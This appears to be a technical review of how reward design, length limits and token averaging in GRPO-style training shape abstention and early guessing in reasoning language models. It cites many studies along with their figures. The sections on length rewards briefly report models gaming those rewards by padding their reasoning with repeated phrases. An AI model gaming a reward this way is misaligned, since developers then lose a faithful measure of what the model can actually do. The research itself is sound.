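The usual reward eliminated abstention. Penalising wrong answers cut them by almost three quarters, but the model also lost more than a third of the right answers it could have given. With the same penalty, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.0% of the questions, and its right answers fell from 23.0% before training to 11.9%.

Gao and colleagues trace this to GRPO's group comparison. Early in training, when a group includes abstentions, its other attempts are often all wrong. If seven attempts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65, however small the penalty for a wrong answer. The model learns to abstain before it has explored what it can answer. Once every attempt in a group abstains, the rewards are equal and learning stops.

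One remedy makes the reward for each attempt depend on the whole group of attempts at the same question. If at least one attempt is right, the question counts as answerable, and abstentions get −1, as wrong answers do. If none is right, abstentions get +1. Training begins partly on the usual reward, so that the model first learns to answer.

Under a tight length limit, this rule could teach the model to give up on problems it could solve with a longer limit, because a problem that no attempt finishes within the limit would look unanswerable.

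Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything loses points. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability that the model would answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When they switched off the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

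Developers often add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but this term did not prevent the collapse. Its pull weakens along with the reward signal as the probability of answering approaches zero. A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

Their analysis also finds that GRPO can cancel the effect of a carefully chosen penalty $\lambda$ for wrong answers. If one attempt in a group of $G$ answers and the rest abstain, its advantage is $+\sqrt{G-1}$ when right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ when wrong, whatever $\lambda$ is. The update therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above one half. With $\lambda = 4.5$, the model should answer only when that chance is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or about 82%, but it learns to answer when the chance is between 50% and 82% as well.

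Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer in training and report its confidence. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$r = \alpha Y + 1 - (Y - q)^2 \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The last term is largest on average when the model's confidence equals its true chance of being right. After training, developers withhold low-confidence answers. With $\alpha = 2$, accuracy rose from 43% to 69% in the small model, and the share of questions it answered after the confidence filter rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so they haven't shown that the model can state its confidence in words.

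None of these schemes decides what a truncated attempt should earn, and under a length limit that choice matters as much as the penalty. With the same chances as before, 25% for a guess and 10% for continued work, the average rewards are:

| Scheme | Guess now | Keep working | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong −1, truncated −1 | −0.50 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Wrong −1, truncated 0 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
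| "I don't know" earns 1, wrong 0, truncated 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Confidence report with $\alpha = 2$, truncated 0 | 1.31 | 0.30 | not available |

The top scheme favours giving up, as does the one from Mohamadi and colleagues. If a truncated attempt carries no penalty, the model does best to keep working and never gains by answering "I don't know", so it may overrun instead of admitting defeat, as it can under masking. The confidence report would at least attach a stated confidence to the guess, but it favours stopping even more than the ordinary reward does, because an honest "25% sure" earns most of the accuracy term and a truncated attempt contains no report.

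The third scheme resembles the one in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which scores an expression of uncertainty as highly as a correct answer. A model that only maximised this reward would never answer. In practice, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper argues that the easiest way for the model to raise its reward was to keep its confident answers and replace doubtful ones with expressions of uncertainty, since that changes the model least. The model might not keep this balance under longer training or a tight length limit.

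*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severe losses, particularly in larger models. Its tests included mathematics problems. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user sets a risk level $t$ between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns a reward of $2t - 1$. If right and wrong answers earn 1 and −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$.

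### Rewarding length

*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested rewards for longer responses, a possible way to counter early stopping. It concluded that longer responses are a consequence of better reasoning, not its cause, and that rewarding length may lead to reward hacking.

One such reward gives every attempt $L/L_{\max}$, the share of the limit that an attempt of length $L$ uses, plus one point if the answer is right. Halfway to the limit, a guess with a 25% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.75, compared with about 1.10 for continuing. Guessing has the higher expected reward only in about the last 15% of the available length. But an attempt that rambles until the limit and never answers gets a full point, almost as much as a short correct solution.

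The team behind *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* reproduced this reward in the run described earlier, in which the limit was cutting off 52.9% of attempts by step 54. (The reward that Yeo and colleagues designed is a different one.)

The team's own length reward rises until an attempt uses half the length limit, then falls. The team combines this reward with a check of the answer's format, but never checks whether the answer is right. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way improved its average score across three tests from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for training on correctness.

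When the team moved the peak to the limit, attempts grew longer until they were truncated. With the peak at a tenth of the limit, attempts kept getting shorter, and accuracy fell after an early rise. Even the well-tuned version gives a neatly formatted guess of medium length the same reward as a solution, so it discourages only short guesses. The team also saw responses that repeated phrases and kept switching approaches without making progress.

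Yeo and colleagues made the reward depend on both length and correctness. Right answers earn more when they are short, and wrong answers are penalized less when they are long, so an unsure model has a reason to continue. Lowering the reward for a right answer relative to a wrong one made responses longer. They call this "trained risk aversion", because the two rewards determine how sure the model must be before stopping is the better choice. The measurements show only a change in length, but the stopping rule predicts that change.

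With enough training, the model learned to exploit that reward too. On hard questions it lengthened its reasoning by repeating itself, and it used "alternatively", a sign of trying another approach, less often. A penalty for repeated phrases helped, most of all when it applied to the repeated tokens rather than the whole attempt. *What Broke & Why* also recommends a penalty for repetition, along with a stronger pull towards the original model and a penalty for overlong attempts.

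### How the update averages over tokens

The length of attempts can change even when the reward doesn't depend on it, because the update also depends on how much weight each token gets. Standard GRPO divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length, while many developers, including He and colleagues, average over all tokens in the batch.

Suppose a lucky guess of 500 tokens and a full solution of 8,000 tokens have the same advantage. The standard method averages over each response's own tokens, so each token of the guess, including the end-of-sequence token, gets 16 times the weight of a token in the solution. Averaging over all tokens makes these weights equal, so the update reinforces the early ending much less relative to the solution.

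Published advice conflicts on whether to average over all tokens. *DAPO* found that the standard method led to an unhealthy growth in response length, because it barely penalises each token in a long, garbled attempt. Averaging over all tokens made training more stable and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41% to 42%. *What Broke & Why* reports that averaging over all tokens makes correct answers longer for no gain, and recommends the standard method with a hard length cap as a backstop.

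Both can be right, because averaging over all tokens gives the longest attempts more influence on the update, and those attempts succeed in some runs and hit the limit in others. Under a tight limit, a developer therefore has to choose between strongly reinforcing short lucky guesses and strongly discouraging long, unfinished reasoning.

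## Which changes to the limit, the tasks or the prompt reduce early guessing?

Under the common reward scheme, an early guess has a higher expected reward than continuing when its chance $g$ of being right exceeds the chance $c$ that further work will produce the right answer in time. Developers can change these chances without changing the reward. A longer limit raises $c$, and problems that are harder to guess lower $g$. Few experiments on these changes count guesses, so the best evidence is usually a model's accuracy on hard problems when the limit is generous.

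### Choosing the limit

A length limit gives a model little reason to guess if few attempts reach it. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) set a limit of 16,000 tokens for three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, so that fewer than 10% of attempts would exceed it at the start of training.

An average truncation rate of 10% could mean that a tenth of the attempts at every problem are cut off, which lowers $c$ only slightly. It could also mean that every attempt is cut off on a tenth of the problems, where $c$ is then zero and only a lucky guess can earn a reward. Real runs are probably somewhere in between, because harder problems need longer responses, so developers should log the truncation rate for each problem as well as the average.

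The highest limit the hardware allows isn't always best for accuracy, because longer reasoning can reduce it. Nohara and colleagues trained families of models under the same 16,000-token limit and varied how strongly the reward penalised length. In many settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked at an intermediate length, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, for example, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with a length penalty, using about 6,600 tokens per response, and 19.5% without one, using more than 12,000.

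On AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics tests, the two Qwen models improved over the whole range of lengths, one from 27.4% to 35.6% and the other from 13.3% to 21.5%. A length ideal for one set of problems can therefore be too short for a harder set. These results don't identify the best limit, because the team varied the penalty instead.

To explain the peak, the researchers sampled 16 or 64 responses per problem and recorded the most common answer. As responses got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, but individual responses differed from it more often. Short responses also disagreed with one another in three of the four settings shown in detail, and their most common answer was wrong more often. Early guesses would produce this pattern, but so would compressed reasoning that often fails.

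Responses can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the limit. In a preliminary run, Nohara and colleagues generated attempts at 512 problems at a time, then updated the model in batches of 32 problems. By the last update, the model had changed 15 times since it wrote the attempts. Its responses got shorter and its test scores fell. When they updated the model only once per set of attempts, responses grew longer and scores stayed stable. Developers should check for this problem before attributing shorter responses to the limit.

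### Raising the limit in stages

Raising the length limit in stages saves training time and still gives the model room for long answers later. He and colleagues took the idea from DeepScaleR, whose developers raised the limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice, once with a limit of 16,000 tokens throughout and once with 8,000 for the first 540 steps and 16,000 after that. Both runs reached about 60% on AIME 2024. The staged run needed about 500 steps after the switch to catch up, but it saved about 100 hours over 1,000 steps.

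Raising the limit therefore seems to have undone most of any harm from early shortening. Length and accuracy both started rising as soon as the limit did. If the staged run had kept a habit of guessing, it should have ended with lower accuracy than the other run, because guesses are almost never right on AIME. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and He and colleagues measured accuracy during training with eight responses to each, so a gap of a few points would be hard to see. Both runs also ended under the same 16,000-token limit, so the comparison can't show what either lost relative to a run with a higher limit.

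The large losses that Zavidnyi and colleagues measured came from models trained under a single tight limit. A later training stage with a longer limit might have recovered some of that accuracy, but the amount probably depends on how firmly the model had learned to stop early. An update can reinforce continuing only if at least one attempt in the group continues. If the model still continues in 10% of its attempts, a group of eight has a 57% chance of including one that does. If it continues in only 1%, the chance is 8%.

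He and colleagues' recipe includes several choices that keep a model's behaviour varied, which may have helped their model recover:

- They generated attempts at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At 0.6, the variety of token choices fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and learning eventually stalled.
- They added a bonus for variety whenever it dropped below a set level.
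- They left out the usual term that pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour, because it held back gains in the later stages.

At the start of each stage, they also removed problems that the model had solved in every attempt during the previous stage, so that the extra room went to harder problems.

The timing of the switch to a higher limit may matter too. He and colleagues raised the limit once performance had levelled off, which gets the most out of the stage that uses less compute but also gives the model more time to settle into a habit of stopping early. A developer worried about guessing would have reason to switch sooner.

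### A separate limit for each problem

A single limit is usually too loose for easy problems and too tight for hard ones. *The Halt Vector* estimates the effect without any training, using stored responses from a 7-billion-parameter model that attempted 3,000 problems eight times each. Correct answers took about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. The paper then scores the attempts with a reward for short, correct answers and counts the problems on which all eight attempts get the same score, since the model learns nothing from them.

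When all problems shared one limit, about 52% of them gave no signal. This can happen when every attempt at an easy problem is right and within the limit, or when every attempt at a hard one exceeds it. The share fell to about 1% when each problem had its own limit, set at the 30th percentile of the lengths of its right answers. The 1% presumably excludes the 17.4% of problems that no attempt solved, since they have no right answers to set a limit from.

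A limit that gives a clear signal about length can still reward guessing. If a model solves a problem with probability $a$ when it has enough room, and a fraction $q$ of its right answers fit within the limit, then a guess at the start pays when

$$g > q \times a$$

With $a = 0.55$ and a hard limit at the 30th percentile, the model finishes correctly only 16.5% of the time, so a guess with a 25% chance of being right is better. Continuing to work beats guessing only if more than 45% of the right answers fit within the limit. At the 90th percentile, it succeeds 49.5% of the time.

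The paper's training runs avoided most of this incentive, because a long right answer never scored below a wrong one, but the clearer signal barely shortened the reasoning. On problems from the AMC, another American mathematics competition, the best per-problem length penalty cut reasoning by 4.5%, and a single penalty for all problems cut it by 5.9%. Accuracy was 83.0% and 80.3% respectively, compared with 81.3% before training. These differences are small enough to be noise.

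Per-problem limits can also prevent the opposite of early guessing, when a model reasons at length in a reply that is supposed to be direct. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies hybrid models, which choose between reasoning first and answering directly. Training often gives a higher reward for a correct direct answer, so models learn to put their reasoning inside the direct reply. In AutoThink, an earlier hybrid model, direct replies to AIME 2024 problems averaged 10,845 tokens after the first stage of training, compared with 11,976 for replies that reasoned openly.

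For each question, Gan and colleagues limit direct replies to twice the average length of the final write-ups that follow the reasoning in openly reasoned attempts. A direct reply over the limit scores −2, even if it is right. Within the limit, a right answer scores 2 and a wrong one −1, while an openly reasoned answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Without the length rule, the share of direct replies containing words such as "wait" rose from 3.9% at step 100 to 94.2% at step 500. With it, the share at step 500 was 5.1%.

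This scheme discourages poor direct guesses. A direct answer earns $3g - 1$ on average and open reasoning earns its success rate $a$, so a direct answer pays only when

$$g > \frac{1 + a}{3}$$

which is about 52% for $a = 0.55$. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model answered directly on only 1.7% of AIME 2024 attempts, compared with 29.4% on the easier AMC problems. Its average accuracy on five tests rose from 37.0% to 41.0%, while its responses became less than half as long. However, a wrong answer after open reasoning still scores the same as a truncated attempt, so a model that has started to reason has the usual incentive to guess before the 16,000-token limit.

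### Several problems in one attempt

Another way to keep a short limit is to put three problems into each attempt and give credit for every right answer completed before the cut-off, as in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way under a shared limit of 8,000 tokens. Training used 79% fewer tokens per step than ordinary GRPO with a 32,000-token limit.

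Over 1,000 steps, the accuracy part of the reward rose from 0.14 to 0.51, and the average attempt shrank from 6,867 tokens to 5,034. Yang and colleagues then tested this model and a 4-billion-parameter one on single problems from nine mathematics tests:

| Model | Average accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 75.3% → 77.7% | 15,336 → 11,914 |
| 8 billion parameters | 68.8% → 69.7% | 13,042 → 9,891 |

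The response lengths are evidence against a fixed habit of stopping early. A limit of 8,000 tokens for three problems allows about 2,700 tokens each, yet the trained models still wrote around 10,000 to 12,000 tokens on a single test problem. The models that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under a tight limit stayed much closer to that limit. The two cases aren't directly comparable, though, because the training problems in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* were probably much easier than the test problems. Even before the model had adapted, it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens on three training problems combined.

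The accuracy results are less informative because Yang and colleagues compare the trained models only with the versions they started from, not with the models trained under the 32,000-token limit. Their method clearly reduces the compute needed for each step, but they did not measure how many tokens either method needs to reach the same accuracy. Results also vary by test. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved two more problems on AIME 2024 and two fewer on AIME 2025.

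How strongly a shared limit encourages guessing depends on what else the tokens could achieve. Suppose that extra work on one problem raises its chance of success by $\Delta p$ but leaves no room for other problems $k$, which the model would have solved with probabilities $p_k$. The expected reward then changes by

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\Delta p - \sum_k p_k\right)$$

If working out the first problem properly raises its chance from 25% to 55%, and the same tokens would have given a 60% chance on another problem, the change is $(0.30 - 0.60)/3 = -0.10$, so the model does better by guessing and moving on. If the tokens are not needed elsewhere, the same work adds 0.10. The incentive to guess is therefore strongest when a group mixes one hard problem with easier ones, and grouping problems of similar difficulty should weaken it.

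Yang and colleagues also describe practical conditions for the method. A very long first solution can leave no room for the other two. Developers can't mask truncated attempts, because that would throw away the partial credit. They must also divide the reward by three even if the model answers only one problem. Otherwise, the model could raise its score by skipping the hard ones.

### Removing guessable tasks

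The filters described earlier, which remove multiple-choice questions and problems that a model can answer without reasoning, lower $g$ on the problems that remain.

Even competition problems with open answers can be partly guessable. *The Halt Vector* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 16% of AMC problems correctly when forced to answer without reasoning. Its accuracy was 86% at the point where its confidence levelled off, typically after about 1,600 tokens. The 16% average probably combines some problems whose answers the model knows at once with many that it can't guess.

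The filter has to test complete answers. Checking only the probability that the model gives to the first token of the right answer takes less compute, but in tests this probability was often high before the model had done any reasoning, because the answer's format made that token likely. A filter based on this check could remove problems that require reasoning.

No filter removes every guessable problem. If the model can guess the answer to a remaining problem 5% of the time, guessing immediately has a higher expected reward than reasoning only when the chance of finishing correctly is below 5%, which is rare with a generous limit but common with a tight one. Filtering therefore works best with a limit that is long enough for the hard problems.

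A test of direct answers also misses problems that become guessable partway through an attempt, such as the question about the least odd prime factor. A more thorough filter could stop attempts partway through, force an answer, and compare its accuracy with the success rate of attempts that continue. Problems where the forced answers do better would reward stopping early under that limit. None of the projects described here has tried this, and it would take much more compute than testing direct answers.

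### Stating the budget in the prompt

A model has an incentive to guess early partly because it doesn't know where the limit is. A model that knows the limit can work until just before reaching it and then guess.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow a length stated in the prompt. Each training problem ended with an instruction to think for a particular number of tokens, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

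$$r = \text{correct} - 0.0003 \times |n_{\text{target}} - n|$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $n$ is the length of the response. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3 points.

This reward removes most of the incentive to stop before the target. If the target is 3,000 tokens, a guess with a 25% chance of being right earns −0.35 on average after 1,000 tokens and 0.25 at the target, where further work may also have improved the model's chances. The model can still guess at the target, but the user has asked for an answer at that point.

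The trained model's average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems, but 20–40% off on other subjects. Accuracy rose steadily as the target increased, so the model was using the extra tokens. Its accuracy was about 1% below that of the same starting model trained under a 4,000-token limit without targets, and most of the gap came from AIME.

A second version treats the stated length as a maximum. A correct answer earns half a point at the maximum and up to a full point if it is shorter, while a wrong answer earns nothing. This version matched the accuracy of the model trained without targets, but its reward brings back some of the incentive to guess. A guess far below the maximum with a 25% chance of being correct earns up to 0.25 points on average. Working until the maximum earns an average of 0.275 points if the chance of being correct is 55%, but guessing early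 could earn more if that chance were below 50%.

Stating a budget without training the model to follow it has less effect. In Carlon and colleagues' experiment, raising the announced limit 32-fold barely changed how much the model wrote. Hou and colleagues put the limit in the prompt throughout training, but their models still lost accuracy on AIME when the limit was tight. Aggarwal and Welleck requested at most 3,600 tokens in their tests, so their results don't show whether a model trained to follow a stated budget would use a much larger one well.

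### Forcing a conclusion

Software can also interrupt a model shortly before the limit and make it answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 30 models with two sets of mathematics problems in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*. They stopped each response 25 tokens before its budget ran out and added a message that began "Time's Up!" and asked for the final answer. The models were consistently more accurate this way than when their responses were cut off, until the budget was large enough for most responses to finish.

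They also tried prompting models to answer quickly, then check and correct the answer. With 150 tokens per problem, Qwen2.5-32B solved 88.8% of school-level word problems with this prompt, up from 56.3% with a prompt to reason step by step. The new prompt helped much less with models that DeepSeek had trained to reason, because they write out their reasoning before anything else. Sun and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results show that forcing an answer helps in testing, but not what it teaches a model in training.

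If training forces the model to answer at the length limit, every attempt that reaches the limit still gets a guess. In the earlier example, continuing to work then earns a higher average reward than guessing immediately (0.325 against 0.25), so the model no longer has an incentive to stop early.

A forced stop can still teach a model to guess if training treats it as the model's own decision. Suppose the software inserts the token that ends the reasoning and the answer happens to be right. If the update includes the inserted token, the model becomes more likely to write it at similar points on its own. Developers can avoid this by excluding inserted text from the update while keeping it visible to the model. The model can then learn to give its best answer when that text appears and to keep working otherwise.

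In Zavidnyi and colleagues' imitation experiment, training on forced answers nearly halved a model's accuracy. The training included no reward for continuing to reason, which could have corrected the habit of stopping early. By contrast, the recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* interrupts reasoning at varying lengths, so the model is less likely to learn to treat any particular length as a signal to stop.

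Forced answers are also much less likely to reward lucky guesses when the problems are open-ended. If the limit interrupts all eight attempts in a group and each forced answer is a random guess among four options, the update reinforces the reasoning before a correct guess in about 90% of groups. With random guesses on AIME, where answers are integers from 0 to 999, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups.

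Inserting the end-of-reasoning token on its own may not stop the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted it into the responses of four models at points chosen by two early-stopping methods. In 1.3% to 33.9% of responses on average, depending on the model and the method, the model kept reasoning in the part meant for the answer and then wrote a second end-of-reasoning token.

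The problem was most common when the token cut off the most reasoning. For one 14-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, the rate was low when the token cut off less than a fifth of the reasoning and about 40% when it cut off more than nine tenths. The problem never occurred when the model ended its reasoning itself. The extra text also looked like reasoning, since it contained words such as "wait", which almost never appeared after the second token.

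When Koh and colleagues increased the same model's attention to the inserted token, it resumed reasoning much less often. On the 99 mathematics responses in which it had resumed before the change, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, which suggests some of the answers still needed the extra reasoning. Accuracy on the other 401 responses rose by about three points, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

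If training software inserts only this token and then allows a short space for the answer, the model may keep reasoning in that space and be cut off again. The attempt then earns no reward, which restores the incentive to guess before the limit. A message that already contains the start of the answer, like the one Sun and colleagues used, should make this less likely, although Koh and colleagues did not test one.
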